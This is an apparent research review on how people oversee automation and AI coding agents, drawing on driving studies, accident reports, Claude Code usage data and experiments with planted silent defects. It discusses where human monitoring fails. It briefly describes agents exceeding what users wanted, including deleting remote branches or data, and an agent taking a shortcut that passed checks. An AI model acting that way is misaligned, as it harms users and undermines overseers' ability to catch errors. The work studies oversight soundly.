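Automation can delay drivers' response to a hazard even when they see it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with the automation on and had less time left before a collision. Most of them anticipated hazards when driving by hand but tended to react to them under automation. There was little evidence that they looked at the hazards later. The only significant delay in looking was for a pedestrian who never stepped into the road, and the researchers suspect that it was a chance result.

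### How long it takes to take over

Researchers have measured takeovers in cars more often than in any other setting. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from the takeover request or critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button.

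The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The table shows what changed takeover times when researchers varied one condition within an experiment.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
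| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a video | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound added or used instead of a purely visual request (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget, because they don't have to hurry and can check the mirrors and sit up properly first. In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took nearly 20 seconds on average, which is a poor measure of how fast they could have been. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do it quickly. Liang's (2025) review of later research, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, also reports that longer time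 budgets generally go with slower but better takeovers.

Holding a device slows drivers mostly because moving an arm back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request to take over. Developers don't have that delay, and one with her hand near the Escape key might well respond faster than the average driver. Even a response time of 2.72 seconds would be quick enough to stop the deletion in the invented run, where the developer had 5 seconds.

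But 486 of the 520 averages came from drivers who received a takeover request, which she would not get. The other 34 were slightly shorter on average, at 2.40 seconds, even though requests made people faster in experiments that tested their effect directly. This is probably because the experiments without requests mostly studied Level 2 driving, in which people were supposed to be watching the road, and often used more urgent events. These results don't show how long someone takes to notice a problem when there is no alert or obvious sign of it.

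The published averages also understate the risk in other ways. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and people took over about a second faster the second time, whereas a real failure is more likely to be a driver's first. Averages also hide slow individuals, and conditions with longer average times had wider spreads (the correlation was 0.82). In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a talk on the results, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A system designed around the average driver would fail a large share of drivers. They also pointed out that their analysis covered only takeover time, not how well people drove afterwards.

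In a 2014 simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues studied how drivers take back control from automation. The automation switched itself off either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering. They had better control when the handover came at a predictable time, but only after about 10 seconds.

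The studies behind the 2.72-second average count a driver as having taken over once she brakes or touches the wheel, but in the other kind of study drivers were still swerving slightly half a minute later. Taking hold of the wheel may therefore account for less than a tenth of the time a driver needs to regain steady control, though the experiments differ too much to give an exact figure.

For a developer, pressing Escape corresponds to the driver's first intervention, and making correct changes to the project again to stable steering. Unlike the driver, she can take her time making those changes, as long as nothing else is still running.

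### Seeing the object and hitting it anyway

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the driving experiment most relevant to anyone who relies on passive watching. Researchers at Volvo had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation didn't react to the object, so the driver had to respond.

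Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed into the object with their eyes on it. The margin of error is from about 19 to 39 percent.

The drivers had explicit instructions about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. Reminders when they looked away kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither the instructions nor the reminders prevented the crashes. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded, and some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel at all.

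Trust seems to have made the difference. Drivers who trusted the automation highly tended to respond later or not at all, and all the drivers who crashed were in this group. A plausible explanation is that they saw the object, assumed the car had detected it too, and realized too late that the car wouldn't respond. Victor and colleagues conclude that to stay engaged, drivers must understand that they need to act, not just look at the threat.

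The result matters because most proposals for keeping a watcher attentive try to ensure that she is looking, and these drivers were already looking. They had level 1 situation awareness and may have had level 2, since a stationary car in the lane isn't hard to recognise. They were wrong at level 3, about what the automation would do next. A developer could make the same mistake if she reads that the agent is about to remove "data", finds it slightly odd, and assumes that the agent has a reason. She is less likely than the drivers were to correct the assumption in time, because she can't see the damage coming.

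Participants may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them come to harm on a test track, which would have made them more willing to wait than they would be on a motorway. The experiment also tested something close to the worst case, half an hour of faultless driving followed by a complete failure. It covered only one kind of event, so the 28 percent can't serve as a general rate at which attentive watchers fail to act.

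In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten and colleagues re-examined recordings of 54 participants from the same series of experiments. They found that certain patterns of behaviour before the object appeared were associated with crashing, and used them to build an algorithm that predicts which drivers are likely to crash. So at least some of the difference between drivers who crashed and those who didn't existed before the emergency began.

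In related test-track experiments, no drivers crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before they reached the same kind of obstacle. They were able to avoid it once they knew that doing so was their job. An agent that can detect its own mistake could similarly alert a developer, but she gets no such prompt when it fails silently.

### Two accidents

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single takeover in far more detail than an experiment can, and the danger and motivation are real, but they can't rerun the accident with one thing changed.

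#### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and an alarm alerted the crew. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, described what followed in its 2012 final report.

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

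A stall warning sounded repeatedly, at one point for 54 seconds without a break. The warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose enough for the warning to start again.

The whole crew noticed that the automation had gone and were fully occupied with the problem for the rest of the flight, so the accident isn't an example of vigilance decrement. It shows that people can notice a failure immediately, attend to it closely, and still not understand it in time. It isn't obvious that more attention would have helped them, but a clearer picture of what the aircraft was doing might have.

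The accident can't show that supervising an autopilot caused the misunderstanding. Other Airbus crews who were also supervising an autopilot had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely. The BEA also pointed to gaps in training, since the two co-pilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Automation could still be an indirect cause, because a crew with no automation to rely on would have had that practice every day, but this is an argument that the flight recorder data could not confirm.

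Casner, Geven and colleagues report that 15 of the 16 pilots who later lost all their airspeed readings in the NASA simulator followed the false readings until a stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times. So experienced pilots commonly struggle with this failure, even in a simulator, although most of them, unlike the Air France pilot, got the first response right.

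#### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. About 6 seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards her phone. The operator looked up again about 1 second before the impact and didn't turn the wheel until just before the car hit Herzberg.

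The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly, and having no adequate way to deal with automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

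In this case, the operator first failed to notice the problem, which left hardly any time for the rest of the takeover. We can't tell from the report why she stopped watching. A vigilance decrement could explain it, but so could complacency after many uneventful trips, or a phone that was more interesting than the road. She used the phone for much of the trip, which looks more like a choice to pay attention to something else than a gradual decline in attention. That choice would probably have seemed riskier to her if the car had needed her help every few minutes.

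It also isn't certain that watching the road would have saved Herzberg. Over a quarter of the drivers on Volvo's test track hit an object that they were looking at. The Uber operator had about 6 seconds in the dark to see a pedestrian, realise that the car wasn't going to brake, and act. She would probably have managed it, as the Board says, because a person on the road is a more alarming sight than a garbage bag.

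Investigators write detailed reports on takeovers that end badly, but not on those where the operator brakes in time. Accidents like these two can therefore show that a type of failure happens to professionals when the stakes are real, but not how often it happens.

Accident investigations can also correct assumptions about safeguards, such as the assumption that adding watchers prevents missed signals. Casner and Schooler point out that four pilots were in the cockpit of the Asiana aircraft that crashed in San Francisco in 2013, and none of them noticed its speed falling on an instrument directly in front of them. If four pilots each had a 25 percent chance of missing something, and their misses were independent, all four would miss it only about once in 256 times. One accident can't disprove that calculation, but it suggests that people who watch the same thing together tend to miss it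 together, perhaps because each assumes that someone else would have spoken up.

### Ordinary driving

Drivers supervising partial automation on their daily trips are the closest equivalent to developers using agents at work, because no experimenter tells them to watch and they can do something else whenever they like.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, lent people a Volvo with partial automation for several weeks. It reported in 2024 that they were more likely to do things like check a phone or eat when the automation was on than when they drove themselves. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of such systems described similar distractions. One had been listening to music or talking on the phone and forgot to nudge the steering wheel, so the car beeped and made the driver take over. Interviews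 like these can't show how common such lapses are, and the people who remember one are mostly those whose car alerted them to it.

The evidence that this distraction leads to more crashes is much weaker. In separate work in 2024, the institute and its sister organisation for insurance data compared crash records for cars with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that the automation prevented crashes, and they did not find that it caused more.

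Several explanations could reconcile this with the simulator results. Drivers mostly use these systems on motorways, where little happens. Modern cars have automatic emergency braking, which can brake for some hazards that an inattentive driver misses. The automation may also prevent about as many crashes as the distraction causes. Crash records are also imprecise evidence, because they usually show whether a car was fitted with the automation, not whether it was on at the time.

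The simplest explanation may be that real hazards are rare, so a driver can be inattentive for a very long time without meeting one. A driver in Greenlee's simulator who became 30 percent less likely to detect a hazard had a worse score within 40 minutes, but on the road she might drive for years before the decline made a difference. Crash rates are therefore a better measure of how safe the car, road and driver are together than of whether the driver would have taken over successfully.

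The same gap will probably appear with agents. A team whose developers have stopped reading the feed could go for months without a serious incident, because the agent rarely makes serious mistakes and backups or tests catch most of them. That record would be a good reason to think the team's overall set-up works, but no evidence that the developers are ready to step in.

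## Usage records, surveys and interviews on how people oversee agents

Software can log every time a user approves, refuses or interrupts an agent's action, so companies that sell agents have records of far more oversight than any laboratory could observe. The logs don't show whether the user was looking at the screen. Researchers can ask users, but people often don't notice when their attention has lapsed.

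### How long agents run, and how much there is to read

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Its unit, the "turn", is the same as an agent run.

The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Only about one run in a thousand would last as long as the invented 40-minute run.

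Most runs are therefore far too short for the kind of decline that Mackworth measured. People do many runs in a row, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. But writing a new prompt interrupts the watching, and brief interruptions greatly reduced the decline in Jenkins's experiment. If people miss errors in ordinary short runs, time on watch is probably not the main reason.

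A simpler reason is the amount of text. In the same analysis, a typical session had about four runs, and in each the agent took around 10 actions and wrote 2,400 words on average. At 240 words a minute, a person would need 10 minutes to read that much, and could read only 180 words in 45 seconds. A few very long runs pull up the average word count, so the 2,400 words and the 45 seconds don't describe the same run. Still, the gap is so wide that many users can't be reading everything as it appears.

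The users best able to judge an agent's work had the most to read per prompt. Each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 actions and 3,200 words when the user seemed to be an expert. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. They mostly kept the planning and handed over the execution. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, automating execution hurt recovery the most.

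Knowing the subject seems to help when a run goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into errors, failed tests or similar trouble, 15 percent of those with expert users still ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, compared with 4 percent of those with novices. Novices abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 percent. Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it more than it corrected them, so some of this link may reflect how expertise was measured. The figures also cover only trouble that left a trace in the transcript. A silent failure would not be counted as trouble, and the invented run could even count as a verified success because its tests passed.

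### More auto-approval and more interruptions

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. In the February analysis, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

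Anthropic interprets this combination as a sign of active monitoring, in which experienced users stop approving each step, watch the agent instead, and have learned when to intervene.

But the rise could also be a side effect of switching off the prompts. New users can refuse an action when the prompt appears. Users with auto-approve can object only by interrupting, so they would interrupt more even if they paid no more attention than before. Anthropic includes this change of method in its explanation. It adds in a footnote that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

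This side effect of full auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the interruption rate from 5 to 9 percent, because the rates under the two settings would have to differ a lot. If full auto-approve were the only thing that changed with experience, and sessions had equally many runs with or without it, users would have to interrupt 1 percent of runs with prompts on and 21 percent with auto-approve on. But users can also switch off prompts for particular commands, and then a smaller difference would be enough. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would help settle this.

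The comparison has two other weaknesses. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have behaved differently from the start. Interruptions are also counted per run, and a longer run gives more opportunities to interrupt. If experienced users' runs contain twice as many actions as new users' runs, experienced users interrupt slightly less often per action.

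Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The user's requirements had changed | 5% |

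Only the first reason clearly requires the user to have understood what the agent was doing. If its share is the same among experienced users, they interrupt for this reason in about 3 percent of runs. If 3 percent of runs needed correcting, these users catch all of them. If 12 percent did, they miss three quarters, and the log would be the same in both cases. Mackworth knew when his clock had skipped a step, but nobody has a list of the errors that Claude Code's users overlooked, so the records can't show whether experienced users monitor well.

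A falling number of interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had less to correct, but growing complacency would also have lowered the count.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann et al., 2026) provides newer records from outside the company, using logs that developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 percent of runs, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. They pushed back against the agent's response after about 46 percent of prompts. Most correction therefore seems to happen after the agent has stopped. This is still oversight, but it comes too late to stop a deletion in the 5 seconds before it happens.

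Baumann and colleagues also found that the agent asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of runs, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found, in a much larger sample, that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. People who share their logs with researchers may use agents differently from most users, so both counts could be right.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines the SWE-chat logs with another public collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. This larger collection contains the users' prompts, the agents' responses and the tool calls, but it still doesn't record what users read without reacting to it.

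People also seem to be less involved when agents do more complex work. Anthropic estimated how often a person was involved in the tool calls of agents that companies built on its models. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude made the estimates and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, which would be about four in a run of 480.

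### What a 93 percent acceptance rate shows

Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and presents a way to replace most prompts with automatic checks.

A careful user will accept nearly everything if nearly everything is fine, so the acceptance rate does not measure this fatigue. Here are four invented users who each answer 1,000 prompts and accept 930 of them.

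| User | Requests she should refuse | Of those, refused | Acceptable requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every request and judges perfectly | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Refuses 7% at random without reading | 70 | About 5 | About 65 |
| Catches the rare bad request, and refuses others out of caution | 2 | 2 | 68 |
| Refuses just as many, but misses the bad ones | 2 | 0 | 70 |

The first and third users let no bad requests through, the second lets through about 65, and the fourth lets through both of the bad requests she receives. The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish these users because it combines hits with false alarms.

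The same post offers some evidence that bad requests are rare. To test the automatic checks, Anthropic collected real cases from employees' sessions in which the agent had tried to go beyond what the user wanted, and it assembled only 52. In one past incident at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code project. If such actions are rare, most of the 93 percent probably deserved approval. However, the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. We can't use them to estimate how much people miss, because they exclude any action that everybody overlooked.

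Response times would be more informative than acceptance rates. At 240 words a minute, a person needs 10 seconds to read a 40-word command, so someone who approves it in one second hasn't read it properly, though they may have recognised it as routine. A slow approval doesn't prove that the person read the command, because they may have been away from the screen.

### What developers say they do

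Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most hardly watched their agents, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning during a run. Those who looked at the feed tended to skim it to check that the actions roughly matched the agent's stated plan.

They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many exchanges, instead of reading. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent "starts doing random things". Checking how long a run has taken requires little attention and catches agents that are stuck or have lost track of the task. This habit fits Anthropic's records, in which slowness was the second most common reason for interrupting. Checking the time would not help in the invented run, where the deletion takes a moment and the agent keeps working at its usual pace.

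When they did spot a problem, some developers had given up on correcting the agent midway. One said the agent didn't get back on track even when given the right information, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Starting again is a much easier form of takeover because the developer doesn't have to understand the half-finished work. But restarting is safe only if the failed run hasn't damaged anything outside itself. After the deletion, for example, a developer who restarts still has to find out that today's files are gone.

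The researchers suspect that developers could skip the monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. This matches the opportunity cost account of attention. One developer said that watching and criticising every step doesn't scale for someone who has to move fast, and now writes detailed specifications before the agent starts.

Developers also took shortcuts when checking the work afterwards, and the invented run shows where these can fail. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. In the invented run, the plan would have correctly mentioned clearing out "data_tmp". They took passing tests as proof that the code worked, and the tests in that run passed. They skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, which would help only if it mentioned the deletion. They often just trusted the agent when the technology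 was unfamiliar, and one developer felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can share a mistake.

Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, then spent quite a bit of time understanding the code to change something as small as a font size. This resembles out-of-the-loop performance, but it is one anecdote with no comparison group.

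Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were experienced users who gave small tasks to the agents available in summer 2025. We can't infer from the interviews how many developers watch their agents, or whether people with longer runs watch more. The interviewees' admission that they rarely watch is fairly believable, though, because people talking to researchers about oversight have more reason to exaggerate how closely they watch than to understate it.

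### Cues in a fly laboratory

The developers' cues, such as a long run time, had little to do with what the agent was working on. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, agents analyse videos of fruit flies, and one task is to label each moment of a leg's movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Before trusting any labels, the lead researcher on the agent project uses a better cue than the developers did, a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

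This takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading the log, but only someone who knows how flies walk can do it. It can also miss errors that leave the plot looking plausible. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run without errors.

In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent failed silently. It had to calculate the flies' average speed with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine those averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

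Passi and Singh argue that many feeds display what is easy for the software to show, such as a scrolling log, instead of what a person needs to see in time to act. They give an example from another study, in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The messages came to 7,230 words, or half an hour of reading, and someone monitoring live would also have to judge them before the agents moved on. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that reveal important failures. The plot supports this advice, but one researcher used it to check one kind of analysis, and the fieldwork didn't measure how many more errors it helped him catch.

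### Stepping in on a web agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they watched an agent work in their web browser. Each person completed 20 short tasks with the agent, such as finding a flight or a used car. The software highlighted each action the agent proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The tasks took about a minute and a half to two minutes on average.

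The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how they stepped in.

| Group | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent finished the task |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They tended to keep control, often finishing the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They and the agent took turns |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently handed control back |

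The researchers fixed the number of groups at four in advance, so the method would have produced four groups from any data. The differences between people still matter, because some barely used the controls even though everyone had the same controls and ten tasks in common.

People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early, got stuck in a loop or couldn't easily use a web page. Some took over before it made a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat. Others realised what they wanted only by watching the agent. For example, a user who had asked for toothpaste might realise that the brand mattered when she saw the agent choosing one. An automatic alarm would be unlikely to catch that, since the agent hadn't broken any instructions.

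The recordings don't show how many errors the hands-off group missed. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some failed runs are probably missing. The participants were 20 to 30 years old and used an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model. They finished everything in 60 to 90 minutes, which makes the study a poor test of whether attention fades.

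The researchers then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask for help at those moments. The best model predicted only about 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data, and its overall accuracy was no better than always predicting that nobody would step in. Sixteen people who tried an agent with this kind of prediction still rated it 36.8 percent higher than the original participants had rated the agent without it, but only four of the sixteen had used both. Because such a model is trained on when people step in, it will tend not to flag the errors they usually overlook.

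### The fatigue survey

The claim that overseeing AI is tiring comes mainly from a 2026 survey in which the consultancy BCG questioned 1,488 US workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) reported the survey in the Harvard Business Review article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. People whose work with AI required a lot of oversight described 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026).

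"Oversight" had a broad meaning here. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and her example of low oversight is an AI agent completing administrative tasks. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone would therefore count as doing little oversight. The figures describe the burden of checking AI output in general, so we can't apply them directly to people watching a tool-call feed.

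Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the survey found this kind of fatigue was most likely among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. Among AI users, 14 percent said they had experienced it at some point. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, it was more common in marketing (26 percent) than in software development (18 percent). Agents are particularly common in software development, so watching them is unlikely to be the main cause.

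The survey also can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Jobs that need close checking may be more tiring with or without AI, and exhausted people may feel more overloaded by the same amount of information. BCG itself says only that using AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. The pattern resembles results from laboratory questionnaires, in which people rate vigilance tasks as demanding. But how worn out people feel doesn't necessarily match how many errors they miss. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way, but nobody counted them.

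### From behaviour to attention

Usage records can't prove that a person was reading, though they can sometimes rule it out because there wasn't time. They could also show whether people interrupt less often as a run goes on, which would be the nearest equivalent to a vigilance curve. But a drop in interruptions might not reflect a drop in vigilance, because users may stop the worst runs early, so that the runs still going after half an hour need fewer interruptions.

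Interviews are better than usage logs at explaining why someone doesn't watch an agent. A developer who decided to rely on tests and one who meant to watch but lost focus look the same in a log, but each can tell an interviewer what happened. Neither can report errors they never noticed. Surveys can estimate how common such habits and feelings are, and surveying the same people again after their work changes could provide better evidence about causes.

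To measure how well people detect an agent's errors, researchers need to know when an error occurred and whether the person had a fair chance to see it. Ordinary use rarely provides this information, so researchers have to plant errors in the agent's work and count how many people find them.

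## Controlled studies with people using AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write small Python programs with a coding agent set up to sometimes produce faulty code. They recorded whether each person found and fixed the fault before handing in the work.

### Defects that pass the tests

Each participant did six tasks, in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and the participant could read it, run it on her own examples, edit it or ask the agent about it. The program had to pass a set of automatic checks before she could move on. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

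In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed in another, and had a *silent defect* in the third. Code with a visible failure failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. For example, one program had to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero.

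Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 percent). This improvement isn't evidence against a vigilance decrement, because practice and feedback would make any effect of fatigue hard to see. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round, and one of them said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

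The percentages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants resolved 8 percent of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. The results may overstate how well people check code at work, because two thirds of the tasks started with faulty code and people generally miss more targets when targets are rarer. They may also understate it, because some participants felt they had little at stake and said they would check more carefully at work. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

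### Where the checking broke down

Participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only 6 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. In the other 65, they did some checking themselves, and the researchers traced how far that checking went.

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
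| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted testing, which brings the total to 28.

The largest loss came between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks that were unlikely to expose the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In another five tasks, they produced an output that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. They had level 1 situation awareness without level 2, like the people in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment who knew the facts but not their implications.

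Participants did some extra checking in about 92 percent of first-round tasks and 91 percent of second-round tasks, while recognition of the defect rose from 31 to 54 percent. A log that only counted checks would therefore have shown no improvement. Participants seem to have chosen better tests and understood the results better, although the rise in well-aimed tests was small and could be due to chance.

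### Signs of good checking

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79 percent) where they missed or failed to fix it. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 for defects they resolved and 3.94 for those they didn't. Learning how they had done in the first round didn't noticeably improve the accuracy of their ratings.

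Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked. These ratings were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. But they gave each rating after finishing the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

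The time figures have a similar problem. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the gap overstates the extra time spent looking for errors.

Successful participants also spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for the others. They may have been reading or thinking. Software that treats a lack of input as inattention could therefore misclassify some of its most careful users.

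Sensor measurements were no better than confidence at distinguishing resolved defects from missed ones. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and on average their eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they resolved the defect. Among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed, so the first result probably reflected differences between people. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch couldn't distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, or even correct code from faulty code. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, similarly found that heart-rate variability didn't separate students programming with AI from students programming without it. Brain activity in one task and blinking in another did suggest that the students were less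 engaged when they used AI.

Python beginners resolved 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have learned when to step in, but a study of 36 people is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and interrupting a run may take different skills from reviewing code.

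### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people check the next piece of code more carefully. Each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, but the order varied between participants. This let the researchers compare silent defects that came before the visible failure with those that came after it.

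| When the silent defect came | People | Silent defects resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before that round's visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Straight after it | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with one correct task in between | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The last two rows suggest that a failure makes people suspicious and that a single good result then reassures them, which would fit the older research on complacency. If so, an occasional obvious mistake would be unlikely to keep a watcher alert, because most agents follow an obvious mistake with a lot of work that looks fine.

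The evidence is fragile, though. The bottom row comes from six people, and if they had resolved one more defect, a simple test of the difference would no longer be significant at the usual 5 percent level. They also always encountered the silent defect last in the round, when they may have been more eager to finish. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and different groups got different tasks. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but there were only 11 results to adjust.

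The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It gives an overall success rate of 40 percent for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which implies 14 successes out of 35, but the two groups contain only 13. The missing success more likely belongs to the group of 24, because 13 out of 24 reproduces the paper's p-value of 0.023 and 12 out of 24 doesn't. If it belonged to the group of 11, the result would be considerably weaker.

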